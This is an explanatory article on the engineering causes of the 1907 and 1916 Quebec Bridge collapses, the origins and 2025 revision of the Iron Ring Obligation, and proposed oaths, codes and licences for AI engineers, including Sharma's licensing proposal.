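# The Quebec Bridge Collapses and the Iron Ring as a Model for AI Engineer Ethics

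## How the Quebec Bridge failed in 1907 and 1916

The Quebec Bridge carries a railway across the St. Lawrence River near Quebec City. Its 1,800-foot main span is still the longest of any cantilever bridge, according to Legion Magazine. It took two attempts to build. On August 29, 1907, the southern half of the first bridge fell into the river during construction, killing 75 workers. On September 11, 1916, the middle section of the replacement fell while crews were lifting it, killing 13 more. Canadian engineers later adopted a ceremony in which graduates accept an obligation and receive an iron ring, and people often give the bridge as the reason. Some now want something similar for people who build AI. Whether the comparison is good depends partly on what went wrong at Quebec.

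### The structure

A cantilever bridge balances two arms on each main pier. The cantilever arm reaches out over the water, and the anchor arm runs back to the shore, where an anchorage holds its end down. A suspended span hangs between the tips of the two cantilever arms. In the first Quebec design, the anchor arms were 500 feet long, the cantilever arms 562½ feet and the suspended span 675 feet. Each arm had two parallel trusses, whose main top and bottom members are called chords. The weight of the cantilever arm stretches the upper chords and compresses the lower ones, most of all near the pier.

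Tension pulls a steel bar straight, but compression can make a long steel member bow sideways. Once the member has bowed, the load acts on it at an angle and bows it further.

Each lower chord at Quebec had four upright ribs side by side, each 54 inches deep and nearly four inches thick. A rib of that shape is stiff up and down but weak sideways. Latticing, made of light diagonal bars riveted across the tops and bottoms of the ribs, tied the four together so that they would act as one wide column.

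### The design

The Quebec Bridge and Railway Company owned the project and was chronically short of money. The Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania designed and built the steelwork, with Peter Szlapka as designing engineer and John Sterling Deans as chief engineer. Theodore Cooper, a New York consultant with an excellent record, approved the plans for the owner. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) gives the fullest account of their work. The day after the 1907 collapse, the Canadian government chose the three engineers who wrote it.

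The first plans had a river span of 1,600 feet, but in May 1900 Cooper recommended 1,800. The engineer Frank Griggs writes in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* that the change was meant to save building time and reduce the cost of the piers. The longer span would also break the record held by the Forth Bridge in Scotland, whose two main spans measure 1,710 feet each.

Cooper allowed higher unit stresses for the longer span. Unit stress is the force on a member divided by the area of steel that carries it, and a bridge's specifications limit it. Griggs puts the usual limit at the time at 16,000 pounds per square inch. Cooper allowed 21,000 under the specified train load and 24,000 under a heavier one. In August 1904 he noticed that the stress in the lower chord exceeded his own limit under an extreme combination of loads, and he told Szlapka that it was "all right".

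One official, R. C. Douglas, the bridge engineer of the federal Department of Railways and Canals, criticized the high stresses in July 1903. The department then planned to hire a bridge engineer of its own to check every drawing. Cooper protested that this would make him "a subordinate, which I cannot accept". He went to Ottawa, and the plan lapsed. The Royal Commission's report is inconsistent about the stresses. One appendix notes that New York City had adopted stresses as high for its great bridges, while the formal findings call the Quebec stresses higher than any established by past practice. Either way, high stress limits leave little room for error about the loads or the strength of the steelwork, and the engineers at Quebec were wrong about both.

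The load error was in the dead load, the weight of the structure itself. A designer has to assume this weight before sizing any member, because every member helps to carry it. The designer then calculates the weight of the members as drawn, corrects the assumption, and repeats until the two figures agree. On an ordinary bridge, experience makes the first guess good enough. There was no comparable experience for the Quebec Bridge, and Griggs reports that Szlapka designed the anchor arm using weights for the cantilever arm and suspended span from the earlier 1,600-foot version.

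Nobody repeated the calculation. Design work barely moved between 1900 and 1903 because the owner had no money, and everyone hurried once the government backed the project in 1903. The drawings were complete enough to reveal the error by early 1905, before erection began. Cooper learned of it only in February 1906, from a report on materials, when six panels of the anchor arm were already in place. He estimated that it raised the stresses by 7 to 10 percent, judged that tolerable, and let the work go on. The commission later put the increase at fully 10 percent in the main chords near the piers.

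### Why chord A9-L gave way

The dead-load error made matters worse, but the bridge fell while the stress in its steel was still well below the permitted limit. The failure began in A9-L, a 57-foot section of the lower chord in the anchor arm, close to the south main pier. The matching section in the other truss, A9-R, failed at almost the same moment.

At the time A9-L carried about 14,000,000 pounds on 780 square inches of steel. That is roughly 18,000 pounds per square inch, or three quarters of the permitted maximum of 24,000. Had the load run exactly along the chord's axis, the latticing would only have had to steady the ribs. If the load P runs at a small angle θ to the axis, however, part of it pushes sideways:

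S = P sin θ ≈ Pθ

Here S is the sideways force and θ is in radians, which for small angles is the slope. The force makes the ribs slide lengthwise past each other, as the pages of a book do when someone bends it, and the latticing must resist this. For A9-L the commission calculated a sliding force of 1.55 S between the two middle ribs over one panel of latticing. Four diagonal bars at 45 degrees shared this force, so each carried about 0.35 of it, or 0.54 S.

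Tests on full-size lattice bars and their rivets showed slow slipping at about 50,000 pounds. Setting 0.54 S equal to 50,000 gives S ≈ 92,600 pounds, and therefore

θ = 92,600 ÷ 14,000,000 ≈ 0.0066

That is a slant of about 1 in 150, or about four and a half inches over the length of the chord. A slight initial bow in the ribs could account for part of it, and uneven contact at the joints for the rest.

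The commissioners themselves raised a difficulty with this. Measurements on August 27 implied a slant of about 0.012, nearly double the figure above. The bars broke at about 60,000 pounds, which corresponds to a slant of 0.0079, so the chord should already have failed. They answered that the ribs had some sideways stiffness of their own. Allowing for it lowers the calculated force in each bar to about 51,000 pounds, just past the point at which slipping begins. They called the explanation tentative because it rests on assumptions about the line of the load and the curve of the ribs. But it is consistent with the chord holding for two more days and then breaking in ordinary weather under an ordinary load.

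### What engineers knew about large columns

Szlapka had calculated the latticing. He used, with his own modifications, the only method that American engineers generally knew. The trouble was that this method and its rivals gave wildly different answers. The commission applied them all to A9-L:

| Method | Steel needed in each lattice bar (square inches) |
|---|---|
| Engesser | 7.04 |
| Prandtl, with two assumptions about the column's load | 3.50 or 5.88 |
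| Prichard | 3.78 |
| The textbook *Modern Framed Structures*, with three choices of column formula | 0.75, 1.50 or 3.36 |
| Keelhoff | 2.64 |
| Szlapka's version of the textbook rule, correctly applied | 0.37 |
| The bars as built | 1.15 |

Some of these rules reached American engineers only in the autumn of 1907, so Szlapka could not have compared them all. But the textbook rule alone gave results that differed by a factor of more than four, depending on the column formula used. The commission thought that he would have seen the theory's weakness if he had tried it with different assumptions. Instead he accepted its result and added what he considered a generous margin.

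Tests could have answered questions that the formulas left open. The Phoenix Iron Company, which fabricated the steel and was under the same financial control as the bridge company, owned the most powerful compression-testing machine in existence, and the bridge company's president had authorized any special test the engineers wanted. The engineers ran 78 tests on full-size eye-bars, the flat bars with a pinhole at each end that carried the tension in the upper chords, but they tested no models of the compression chords before the collapse. The eye-bars held up better than the compression chords, and an engineer who examined the debris found one broken eye-bar out of more than 700.

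Older experiments could not fill the gap either. The commission gathered 176 column tests from American records, but most were on wrought iron, which bridge builders had since stopped using. The largest column tested had a cross-section of less than 33 square inches, and A9-L's was nearly 24 times as large.

The Phoenix Bridge Company did not test a model of the chord until November 1907, three months after the collapse. It built the one-third-scale model at its own expense, and Professor William H. Burr supervised the test to destruction. His team raised the load in steps, each time measuring the model for bending and tapping the lattice bars with a hammer to hear whether their tension had changed. They found almost nothing wrong apart from one loose rivet. At a reading of 26,850 pounds per square inch, the lattice rivets sheared and the model failed with a sharp bang. Szlapka, Deans and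 the consulting engineer C. C. Schneider were watching closely, but none of them could tell which part had failed first. Burr corrected the reading for friction in the machine and for the greater strength of the small rivets, which lowered it to about 19,000 pounds per square inch, very near the stress in the real chord when it fell.

In January 1908 the commission tested a second model, with two ribs and latticing about twice as strong. It held to 37,000 pounds per square inch, and this time the ribs buckled before the latticing gave way. The commissioners did not conclude that double latticing would have been enough, because the load in the testing machine was straighter than any load in a bridge. Still, the two tests together clearly show that the latticing was the weak part. They also show that a chord of this kind could look sound until the moment it broke, which matters for judging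 the men who had to decide about A9-L by eye.

### August 1907

Crews began to build out the suspended span in mid-July, and every panel they added raised the force in the lower chords. On August 6 Norman McLure, the inspector who reported to Cooper, wrote that two ribs were out of line at a joint in the cantilever arm. Cooper wired back to ask how it had happened. Three weeks of letters followed. Deans thought the shop had caused the bend. McLure was sure it had appeared under load, because he had inspected the members before erection. Cooper thought something had struck the chord and asked McLure to look for the mark, but McLure found none.

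On the morning of August 27 another inspector, Kinloch, saw that the bend in A9-L had grown. One rib, which McLure had measured at ¾ inch out of line a little over a week earlier, was now 2¼ inches out.

The men at the site disagreed about what this meant. Birks, Phoenix's resident engineer, argued that the bend was old because the stress was still far below its planned maximum, he trusted the designers, and the lattice bars looked undisturbed. His view had some support, since A9-L had fallen in the storage yard before erection and had needed repairs. But McLure's two measurements counted against it, Kinloch was certain the bend was new, and Clark, who had seen the chord in the yard, insisted that it had left there straight. The commission found no evidence that the bend was old.

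Yenser, the foreman, said on the 27th that he would stop erection, but he changed his mind overnight. E. A. Hoare, the owner's chief engineer, could have stopped the work himself but did not. He wrote to Cooper that a halt would have a bad moral effect and might cost them their workforce for the season, and that the next step would add very little stress. He sent McLure to New York instead. McLure and Birks had been reluctant about such a trip because, according to Kinloch, they expected people there to laugh at them. The staff mailed the written measurements, partly because the workmen were already anxious and the staff did not want the news to travel by telegraph or telephone.

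The events of August 29 took place in three cities:

- In the morning the measurements reached Phoenixville, where Deans, Szlapka and a colleague decided that work could safely continue. They told the site by telephone that the bends had been there before the chords left the shop. Szlapka had made a calculation that day, and by his own method it put the lattice rivets at their maximum permitted stress already. The commission could not understand why he and Deans disregarded it.
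- Shortly after 11 a.m. Cooper found McLure at his New York office. At 12:16 p.m. he wired Phoenixville: "Add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts." He believed that erection had already stopped. McLure had promised to wire the decision to Kinloch at the site, and did not.
- The telegram arrived at 1:15 p.m. Deans read it at about three o'clock and arranged a meeting for when McLure came, but he did not pass on the order.
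- Late in the afternoon McLure joined the meeting in Phoenixville. The engineers decided to wait until morning for a further letter from Birks.

At 5:37 p.m., at almost the same minute as that decision, A9-L and A9-R buckled. The anchor arm, the cantilever arm and the unfinished part of the suspended span collapsed within about 15 seconds.

### The dead and the commission's findings

The Royal Commission counted 86 men on the work, of whom 11 escaped, so 75 died. The Government of Canada's *The history of the Québec Bridge* (2021) gives 76, but the commission's count is better because it dates from the inquiry itself and matches the breakdown in a Kateri Center fact sheet: 25 Canadians, 17 Americans and 33 Mohawk ironworkers from Kahnawake, near Montreal. Invention & Technology's *A Disaster's Toll* (1986) puts the Kahnawake dead at 35, but the community's own memorial names 33. The federal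 government and Canada's History's *A Community's Loss* also give 33, and *A Community's Loss* adds that the men left 25 widows and 53 children.

The commission attributed the collapse to errors of judgment by Szlapka and Cooper, a verdict that others have since disputed in favour of blaming the organization around them. Five of its lettered findings bear on the engineering and on the last three days:

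- **(h)** The dead-load error was grave enough to condemn the bridge even if the lower chords had been strong enough, because the finished structure would have exceeded its permitted stresses.
- **(i)** Nothing that anyone did after August 27 could have saved the bridge. Bracing it or taking it down would have put too many lives at risk.
- **(j)** Better judgment by those in charge might have prevented the deaths.
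- **(m)** Nobody connected with the general design fully grasped the size of the task or how thin the data were, and nobody made the special experiments that it required.
- **(n)** Engineers did not yet know enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. They could build a safe one, at the price of considerably more metal.

Findings (i) and (j) are easy to confuse. By August 27 it was too late to save the bridge, but the crew could still have been saved. The commissioners thought the bridge might have stood for days without additional load, and nobody needed a theory of latticing to order the men off it. Finding (n), which concerns the design, is just as important. Ignorance about columns did not make the collapse inevitable, because engineers knew they could allow for it by using more steel or testing first.

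### The second bridge and the failure of 1916

Schneider, who reviewed the design for the government, advised it to discard everything except the span lengths, so that the piers could be reused. A board of engineers from Canada, Britain and the United States took over, this time with full government funding (Griggs, 2016, *Quebec Bridge, part 2*). The new bridge had much heavier cantilever arms (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Quebec Bridge Disaster*) and used a stronger nickel-alloy steel.

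The checking process changed as much as the steel. Griggs's *Quebec Bridge Failure #2, 1916* describes how the board made its own design, compared it with the one by the contractor, the St. Lawrence Bridge Company, and resolved every discrepancy. Both sides had to accept every assumption. The board also had quarter-size compression members tested at the Phoenix works. Members of this type had not been tested before 1907.

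By the summer of 1916 the arms on both sides were ready. The contractor assembled the suspended span, which weighed more than 5,000 tons, at Sillery Cove, floated it to the site and set out to lift it whole, instead of building it outward over the river as in 1907. On September 11 crews connected it to the lifting hangers by 7:40 a.m. and began to jack it up at 8:50. Engineers and officials had come to watch, and several prominent engineers who had been on the span went ashore during a pause. At 10:50, after another short lift, a sharp noise was heard and the span slid off its supports into the river. Thirteen men died and 14 were injured.

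The failure began in a steel casting at the southwest corner. Each corner of the span rested on a bearing made of three castings and two pins set at right angles, according to a technical account of January 1917 preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Together they formed a universal joint that let the span tilt in either direction as it rose. When the casting fractured, the girder beneath it kicked out, the corner dropped, and the rest of the span followed. The investigators reported in October that the casting was the sole cause. *The Engineering Record*, a trade journal, argued that the designers should have given the castings and the suspension details a larger margin of safety.

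In 1907 the fault was in permanent members of the bridge, whose strength nobody had established, and the finished structure would have been unsafe even if it had survived construction. The casting that failed in 1916 was part of the lifting equipment and would have had no function once the span was in place, so its failure was not evidence against the design of the cantilever arms. The contractor accepted full responsibility within two days, rebuilt the lifting equipment and made a new span. Crews floated the new span out on September 17, 1917, and three days later drove the pins that joined it to the arms.

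## The Ritual, the Iron Ring and the engineer's licence

On January 25, 1922, Herbert Haultain, a professor of mining engineering at the University of Toronto, gave an address called "The Romance of Engineering" at the Engineering Institute of Canada's annual meeting in Montreal. Crews had pinned the new Quebec span into place a little over four years earlier. According to the Corporation of the Seven Wardens' *History of the Ceremony*, Haultain urged engineers to develop a tribal spirit. Later that day he proposed a creed for young graduates, similar to the Hippocratic oath in medicine. Seven past presidents of the Institute were present and immediately formed a committee, chaired by John Fairbairn, chief engineer of the Canadian Pacific Railway. They were the original Seven Wardens, and the corporation named after them still runs the ceremony.

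Haultain first tried to write the text himself, as Chris Bateman recounts in *The secrets of engineering's strange and mysterious initiation ritual*. In October 1923 he suggested asking Rudyard Kipling, the British Nobel laureate, whose poem "The Sons of Martha" honours the people who do the world's practical work so that others can live at ease. The request went out on October 18, and Kipling sent back a draft on November 9. Several accounts, including Bateman's, wrongly date the text to 1922, the year of Haultain's proposal. Kipling and the committee agreed on a final version in early 1925.

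Accounts also disagree about the first ceremony. Bateman places it at the University of Toronto in May 1925, while the Corporation gives April 25 in Montreal. The Corporation is right, and Skulepedia's *The Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer* suggests how the confusion arose. Six engineers took the Obligation at the University Club of Montreal on April 25, at an event originally called a "preliminary rehearsal". Robert Ross, one of the seven, administered it to himself and then to the other five. On May 1, 14 more engineers took it in Toronto, followed the same day by 107 graduating students, the first students to take it.

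### What the engineer promises

Kipling's Obligation is four short paragraphs long. In *Stubborn boundaries*, Paul, Zacharias and colleagues (2023) print the version that one of them received on a card in 2017.

In the first paragraph, the engineer swears on "Honour and Cold Iron" not to "suffer or pass" poor work or defective materials, and not to "be privy to" their approval by anyone else. To suffer bad work is to allow it, to pass it is to approve it, and to be privy to it is to know about it. The promise therefore covers other people's work as well as the engineer's own, though only "to the best of my knowledge and power".

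In the second paragraph, the engineer promises time, thought and care for any works they take on. In the third, they promise to take "fair wages" openly, which rules out bribes and hidden commissions, and to strive against professional jealousy and the belittling of colleagues. They also promise not to "compass or wrest judgement or gratification" from anyone. Paul and colleagues find this clause unclear and think it could even mean that engineers should not judge the ethics of their work. A more natural reading, supported by the wording adopted in 2025, is that engineers must not scheme for a favourable decision or a personal reward.

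In the last paragraph the engineer asks the other engineers in the room, "my betters and my equals", to pardon "assured failures" in advance, and hopes to remember the promise in moments of temptation or weariness. The same engineers witness the promise. The text includes the word "mankind" once, but not "public" or "safety".

Bateman and Skulepedia both report that Kipling preferred the word "obligation" to "oath", but neither gives his reason. EGM Heritage's *Iron Ring Ceremony*, a history page from Manitoba's engineering regulator, describes the Obligation as an expression of intent rather than an oath. Kipling, a Freemason, may also have had Freemasonry in mind, since Freemasons call their initiation promise an obligation. The Ritual also uses the terms "warden" and "landmark", as Freemasons do.

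### The 2025 revision

In 2020 Engineers Canada, the national organization of the engineering regulators, joined those regulators in asking the Corporation to modernize. The Corporation set up a review committee in early 2022. Later that year a conference discussion called "We need to talk about Rudyard Kipling" led to a campaign group, Retool the Ring, as SEFI's *Podcast Season 6 Episode 1* (2025) recounts. The Corporation accepted a new ceremony in late 2024 and introduced it for the centenary. Laughton (2026), in *The Calling of an Engineer*, a briefing for students in Ottawa, gives the new Obligation in full. The main changes are these:

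| Subject | 2017 card | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | "my betters and my equals" | "my mentors and my peers" |
| Bad work by others | "be privy to the passing of" | "participate in the passing of" |
| Thought | "I will not grudge" | "I will openly share" |
| Dealings with others | "compass or wrest judgement or gratification" | "manipulate, obscure judgment or seek personal gain" |
| Conscience | "my own Soul before my Maker" | "my own conscience, before the WORLD" |
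| Hope of remembering | "praying" | "believing" |

Most of the changes modernize Kipling's English and remove the religion, but two alter the promise itself. Replacing "privy" with "participate" narrows it, because an engineer can be privy to bad work just by knowing about it, without taking part. The promise not to "tolerate" bad work may still cover keeping silent. Promising to share one's thought openly requires more than promising not to grudge it, and could conflict with an employer's confidentiality rules.

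The Corporation also replaced a Kipling poem with "The Hand that Wears the Ring" by Gisela Hippolt-Squair, who works for APEGA, the Alberta regulator (APEGA, 2024). It commissioned a French poem as well.

Critics of the old ceremony objected to Kipling's imperialism, the Christian and masculine language, and wording that many graduates could not follow. Paul and colleagues, who belong to Retool the Ring, also argue that so much humility before "betters" could discourage an engineer from speaking up, and that the Obligation limits engineers' responsibility to technical quality. Their example is the aqueduct, begun in 1914, that has supplied Winnipeg with water for about a century. Its construction displaced the village of Shoal Lake 40 First Nation to a man-made island. An engineer could have worked on the aqueduct from start to finish without passing any bad workmanship.

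Kim Farwell, a past president of Alberta's engineering association, defended the old ceremony in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Human Edge* (2011). Farwell argued that Kipling used the Bible as a literary reference, that "he" was ordinary English at the time, and that engineers should explain the history better instead of changing the words. This fairly defends Kipling's intentions, but a promise ought to make sense to the person making it. The Corporation of the Seven Wardens' own review concluded that the old Ritual was failing a significant proportion of participants, according to its *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer*.

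The new text is much easier to understand, and "mentors" is less deferential than "betters". But the revision does little about the aqueduct problem, because the engineer still promises to do the work well and says nothing about whether anyone should do it at all.

### The ceremony and the ring

Each local group, called a camp, runs its own ceremonies. The student journalist Erin Hudson described one for Concordia University graduates in a Montreal chapel in the fall of 2012. It opened with a hammer tapping out SST, for "steel, stone and time", in Morse code on an anvil. A chain ran through the pews, and the graduates held it with one hand as they repeated the Obligation line by line. After another address, engineers who already wore the ring gave one to each graduate. In Manitoba, according to EGM Heritage, an older engineer puts the ring on the graduate's finger and wishes them good fortune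 in work and in life.

Camps used to be more secretive. Bateman interviewed an engineer who was told to delete the email inviting them to a 2012 ceremony at McMaster University. The Ottawa camp now tells students that the ceremony is not secret and sells tickets to their guests, but it still bans phones and cameras.

Engineers wear the ring on the little finger of the working hand, where it touches the paper as they draw or sign. Its surface has rough facets, which Kipling compared to the unpolished character of young engineers. The first rings were wrought iron, and most are now stainless steel. More than half a million people have taken the Obligation, and 28 camps across Canada administer it.

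First World War veterans at a Toronto hospital made the first rings, according to the Corporation of the Seven Wardens. The popular story that the rings came from the wreck of the Quebec Bridge is false. The Corporation calls it "totally unfounded", and the bridge was steel, not iron. But Hudson reports that the Montreal camp kept a rivet from the bridge chained to its ceremonial hammer, which may have helped the story spread.

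### Did the collapse lead to the Ritual?

The belief that the collapse inspired the Ritual is harder to judge. Engineers Canada (2025) writes that Haultain "made it his priority to prevent a similar disaster" after 1907, and the Corporation's *Brief History* says much the same. Neither quotes Haultain to support this.

The surviving words of Haultain and Kipling point to a different motive. According to summaries of his 1922 proposal, Haultain thought the profession lacked a common spirit and that a creed might supply one. Paul and colleagues, drawing on a history by the engineer and lawyer Dan Levert, report that he wanted engineering to find its "tribal soul". Kipling, who did not mention a bridge, wrote that the ceremony was meant to direct the young engineer "towards a consciousness of his profession and its significance", and to remind older engineers to welcome and support the young.

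Older retellings often leave out the bridge as well. *Kipling's Verses Adorn Mystery Cairn* (Morant, 1982) and *The Children of Martha* (Pasupathy, 1993) both explain the Ritual's origin without mentioning the bridge. The Obligation is also an odd response to the 1907 collapse. The Royal Commission found that the steel was good and the shop work sound, and it blamed the design. A promise written with Quebec in mind would surely have covered untested assumptions, or stopping work when in doubt.

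Some circumstantial evidence does connect the bridge to the Obligation. Two of the seven past presidents, Phelps Johnson and George Duggan, had been president and chief engineer of the St. Lawrence Bridge Company when it dropped the replacement span in 1916. John Galbraith, one of the three royal commissioners, had been dean of engineering at Haultain's own university. Some of these men's colleagues probably had the bridge in mind when they talked about an engineer's duties. Still, more than 14 years passed between the 1907 collapse and the speech, and the claim that one caused the other depends on modern accounts. Laughton calls the bridge the "impetus" for the Obligation, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that it was probably part of the background.

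### Oath, code and licence

A Canadian engineer can be subject to an oath, a code of ethics and a licence all at once. They work very differently:

| | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath or obligation | People who choose to take it | Nobody, apart from conscience and the opinion of colleagues | Shame |
| Code of ethics | Members of the body that issues it | That body, as far as its powers of discipline reach | Anything from nothing to expulsion |
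| Licence | Everyone who does the work the law covers | A regulator, with the courts behind it | Suspension or loss of the right to practise; fines for practising without a licence |

The Obligation belongs in the first row. The Corporation's question-and-answer page, *What is the Corporation of the Seven Wardens Inc*, says that neither the Ritual nor the ring has anything to do with regulating engineers, which is the job of the provinces and territories. When Hudson wrote about the Montreal ceremony, engineers wearing the ring were publicly admitting to corruption in Quebec's construction industry, and any penalty they faced had to come from outside the Ritual.

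The force of a code of ethics depends on the law around it. The codes for engineers in Ontario and Quebec look similar, but Ontario's engineering regulation, which contains the province's code, does not treat a breach of the code alone as professional misconduct. In Quebec, the code is itself a regulation, and an engineer who breaks it can be brought before a disciplinary council.

People need a licence because of the work they do, whether or not they have promised anything. The national definition that Laughton quotes covers planning, designing, advising on or supervising work that requires engineering principles and concerns the safeguarding of life, health, property or the environment. To get a licence, a graduate must register with the regulator, pass an examination and gain practical experience. The ring doesn't count towards a licence, and students usually receive it around graduation,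 before they could have gained that experience.

The licence can also come before the Obligation. In *On Cold Iron by Dan Levert*, a review of Levert's book, Patrick Lam (2024) explains that he had a degree in mathematics and computer science rather than engineering. He applied for a licence from Ontario's regulator, then asked his local camp whether he could take the Obligation.

Licensing is older than both the Ritual and the collapse. Manitoba passed a law restricting the practice of civil engineering in 1896, and Quebec, where the bridge later fell, did so in 1898. The Canadian Society of Civil Engineers, which became the Engineering Institute in 1918, had campaigned for both laws. Its members argued that unqualified engineers endangered the public, but they also wanted higher status and less competition.

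The modern system dates from just after the First World War, when the Institute drafted a model law for the provinces. British Columbia, Alberta, Manitoba, Quebec, New Brunswick and Nova Scotia passed engineering acts in 1920. Ontario followed in 1922, a few months after Haultain's speech, but did not make registration compulsory until 1937. Most of the laws came more than 12 years after the Quebec disaster, which may have made the public safety argument more persuasive but cannot have started the campaign.

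Haultain worked to establish licensing for engineers. Skulepedia treats his proposal for a ceremony as a continuation of that work, and the Corporation of the Seven Wardens says he supported regulation but "wanted more for engineers". He meant the Ritual to supplement the licence, which the provinces were already writing into law.

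## Oaths, codes and licences proposed for AI engineers

In most places nobody needs a licence to train or sell an AI model, and the people who do it may have studied engineering, mathematics, computer science or something else. Anyone who wants to copy the Canadian arrangement for AI therefore has to decide which parts to copy, and an oath is the easiest to adopt.

### Oaths

In 2020 the SETI Institute broadcast a discussion of a Hippocratic oath for AI researchers, with Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, as a guest. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a split between people who saw a need for such an oath and others who thought it too simplistic to be useful. These discussions did not lead to a standard oath, and in 2025 a surgeon complained that AI engineers graduate without pledging to do no harm.

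The surgeon was Dana Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, an essay for *Time*. Suskind called the proposed text the "Hinton Oath", after Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer who has warned that people could lose control of AI. Engineers who took it would promise:

- to use their skills to improve human life
- to favour human agency and connection when they are unsure about harm
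- to treat every dataset with dignity, because it contains someone's story
- to credit the sources of their training data and be open about what data their systems use
- to design systems that strengthen people's abilities and judgment
- not to create tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse
- not to build systems meant to deceive or manipulate, including deepfakes and false personas
- to put collaboration, transparency and the long-term health of people and the planet ahead of short-term gain
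- to ask before deployment who benefits, who bears the risks and what the long-term consequences might be

Suskind's nine clauses go further than Kipling's Obligation in one respect, because the engineer promises not to build certain things at all, however well made. An engineer on the Winnipeg aqueduct who had made a promise like the last one would at least have had to ask who would be harmed. But the Obligation also covers other people's bad work. An engineer who saw a colleague skip a safety test could probably keep quiet without breaking any of Suskind's clauses.

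Some clauses concern decisions that a single employee rarely makes, such as whether the company publishes the sources of its training data. The clause about control is also hard to interpret. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), so a strict reader would take this clause as a ban on releasing open-weight models. Suskind offers the text as a starting point for people who know the field better, and does not name a body to administer it or deal with breaches.

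Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported in October that Hinton himself instead wants an approval system for AI like the one the US Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. Such a system would judge the product, whatever its makers had promised. Thompson (2026), in *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to*, still called for an oath covering the whole tech industry.

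Some Canadian engineers have applied the Iron Ring to AI. In McMaster Engineering's *Symbolism of the Iron Ring*, written for a graduating class, two professors who work on AI for healthcare explain what the ring means to them. Thomas Doyle compares the openness he wants from medical AI to the nutrition labels on food. Omar Boursalie warns about retraining a model on data that the model has already influenced. If a hospital's model flags patients who are likely to get worse, and nurses step in and prevent it, the new records will show flagged patients doing well. An engineer who retrains the model on those records could teach it that such patients need less attention, even though none of the data looks faulty.

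In *The engineer's iron ring is part of Canada's national identity*, written for the ceremony's centenary, Wells and Kresta, engineering deans at Waterloo and the University of Prince Edward Island, argue more broadly that an engineer's duties now extend beyond physical safety to psychological well-being and to fair, transparent algorithms. Both pieces begin with the Quebec collapse, but neither proposes a separate oath for AI. Both would broaden the meaning of a promise that only engineers make, which leaves out the many AI developers who trained in other fields.

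### Codes and certificates

AI engineers who join a professional society already have a code of ethics. Under the current code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, adopted in 2018, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. Members of IEEE, a much larger society that grew out of electrical engineering, promise to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first and to disclose dangers promptly. Kipling's Obligation contains no such commitment to the public. The most severe penalty either society can impose is expulsion, so an engineer who never joined, or who doesn't mind leaving, can keep doing the same job.

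IEEE also runs a certification programme. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd*, it lets professionals and organizations show that they meet ethical criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Safety is not a separate category, although parts of it may fall under accountability. A certificate gives customers and employers some evidence that an outsider has checked the holder against these criteria. But the scheme is voluntary, and those who ignore it face no consequence beyond not having the certificate.

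### Sharma's diagnosis

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the most developed proposal for a licence. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she borrows the language of oaths but calls for a full profession with legal power over its members. She argues that harmful AI comes from bad engineering decisions, and that the engineers who make them either don't know how to do better or are told not to.

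Her first example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19 in 2020. Developers produced hundreds within months, some of them in four weeks. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Hospitals were already using some of the tools. Besides the technical errors of poor data and weak methods, developers made an ethical error by selling half-tested products to desperate hospitals.

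Other decisions have no technically correct answer. American courts have used an algorithm called COMPAS in bail and sentencing. Black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend. Yet among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot treat them equally in both ways.

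Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. The tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags go on to reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend (40 percent). In the second it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who do not reoffend (10 percent). Somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up, and Sharma points out that engineers make such choices now, often without any training for them.

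Engineers who see a problem with a product still answer to their employers. In Sharma's account, large companies held back AI products that worried them until the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made waiting too expensive. She doubts that lawsuits or regulation alone can fix this, because plaintiffs struggle to prove what caused their injuries and government is, in her view, too slow, too short of expertise and too open to lobbying.

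### How the licence would work

Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. Academic research and open-source work would be exempt, on the reasoning that a scientist who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. This exemption could be very wide, since a company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months before selling anything. A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would decide which work counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but the board would have to decide whether compiling the data or testing the result also does.

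Applicants would need an accredited education and have to demonstrate their competence. Very few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics, and Sharma wants degrees to include them. The board and professional associations would also write detailed technical and ethical standards. Her model is American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, whose latest full edition took six years of literature reviews, field tests and public comment. She calls the ACM code and the AI standards work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology "threadbare" in comparison.

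Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who, for example, failed to check training data for bias. After an investigation, the board could fine the engineer, order retraining, limit the kinds of work they do, or suspend or revoke the licence.

It can be hard to say who in a large team is responsible if something fails, and this was unclear in the last days of the Quebec Bridge. Sharma bases her solution on the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The primary engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and ruled that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product.

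A licence would also change AI engineers' legal liability. American courts have generally refused to recognize malpractice in computing, partly because the field has no licence or enforceable code. If AI engineers had both, people harmed by their work could sue them for malpractice, even without having been their customers. But engineers would also gain a defence, because a jury in a malpractice case must judge them by what competent members of the profession customarily do, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it may decide that a whole industry's habits are careless. Engineers could also defend themselves by showing that they followed a minority view with respectable support.

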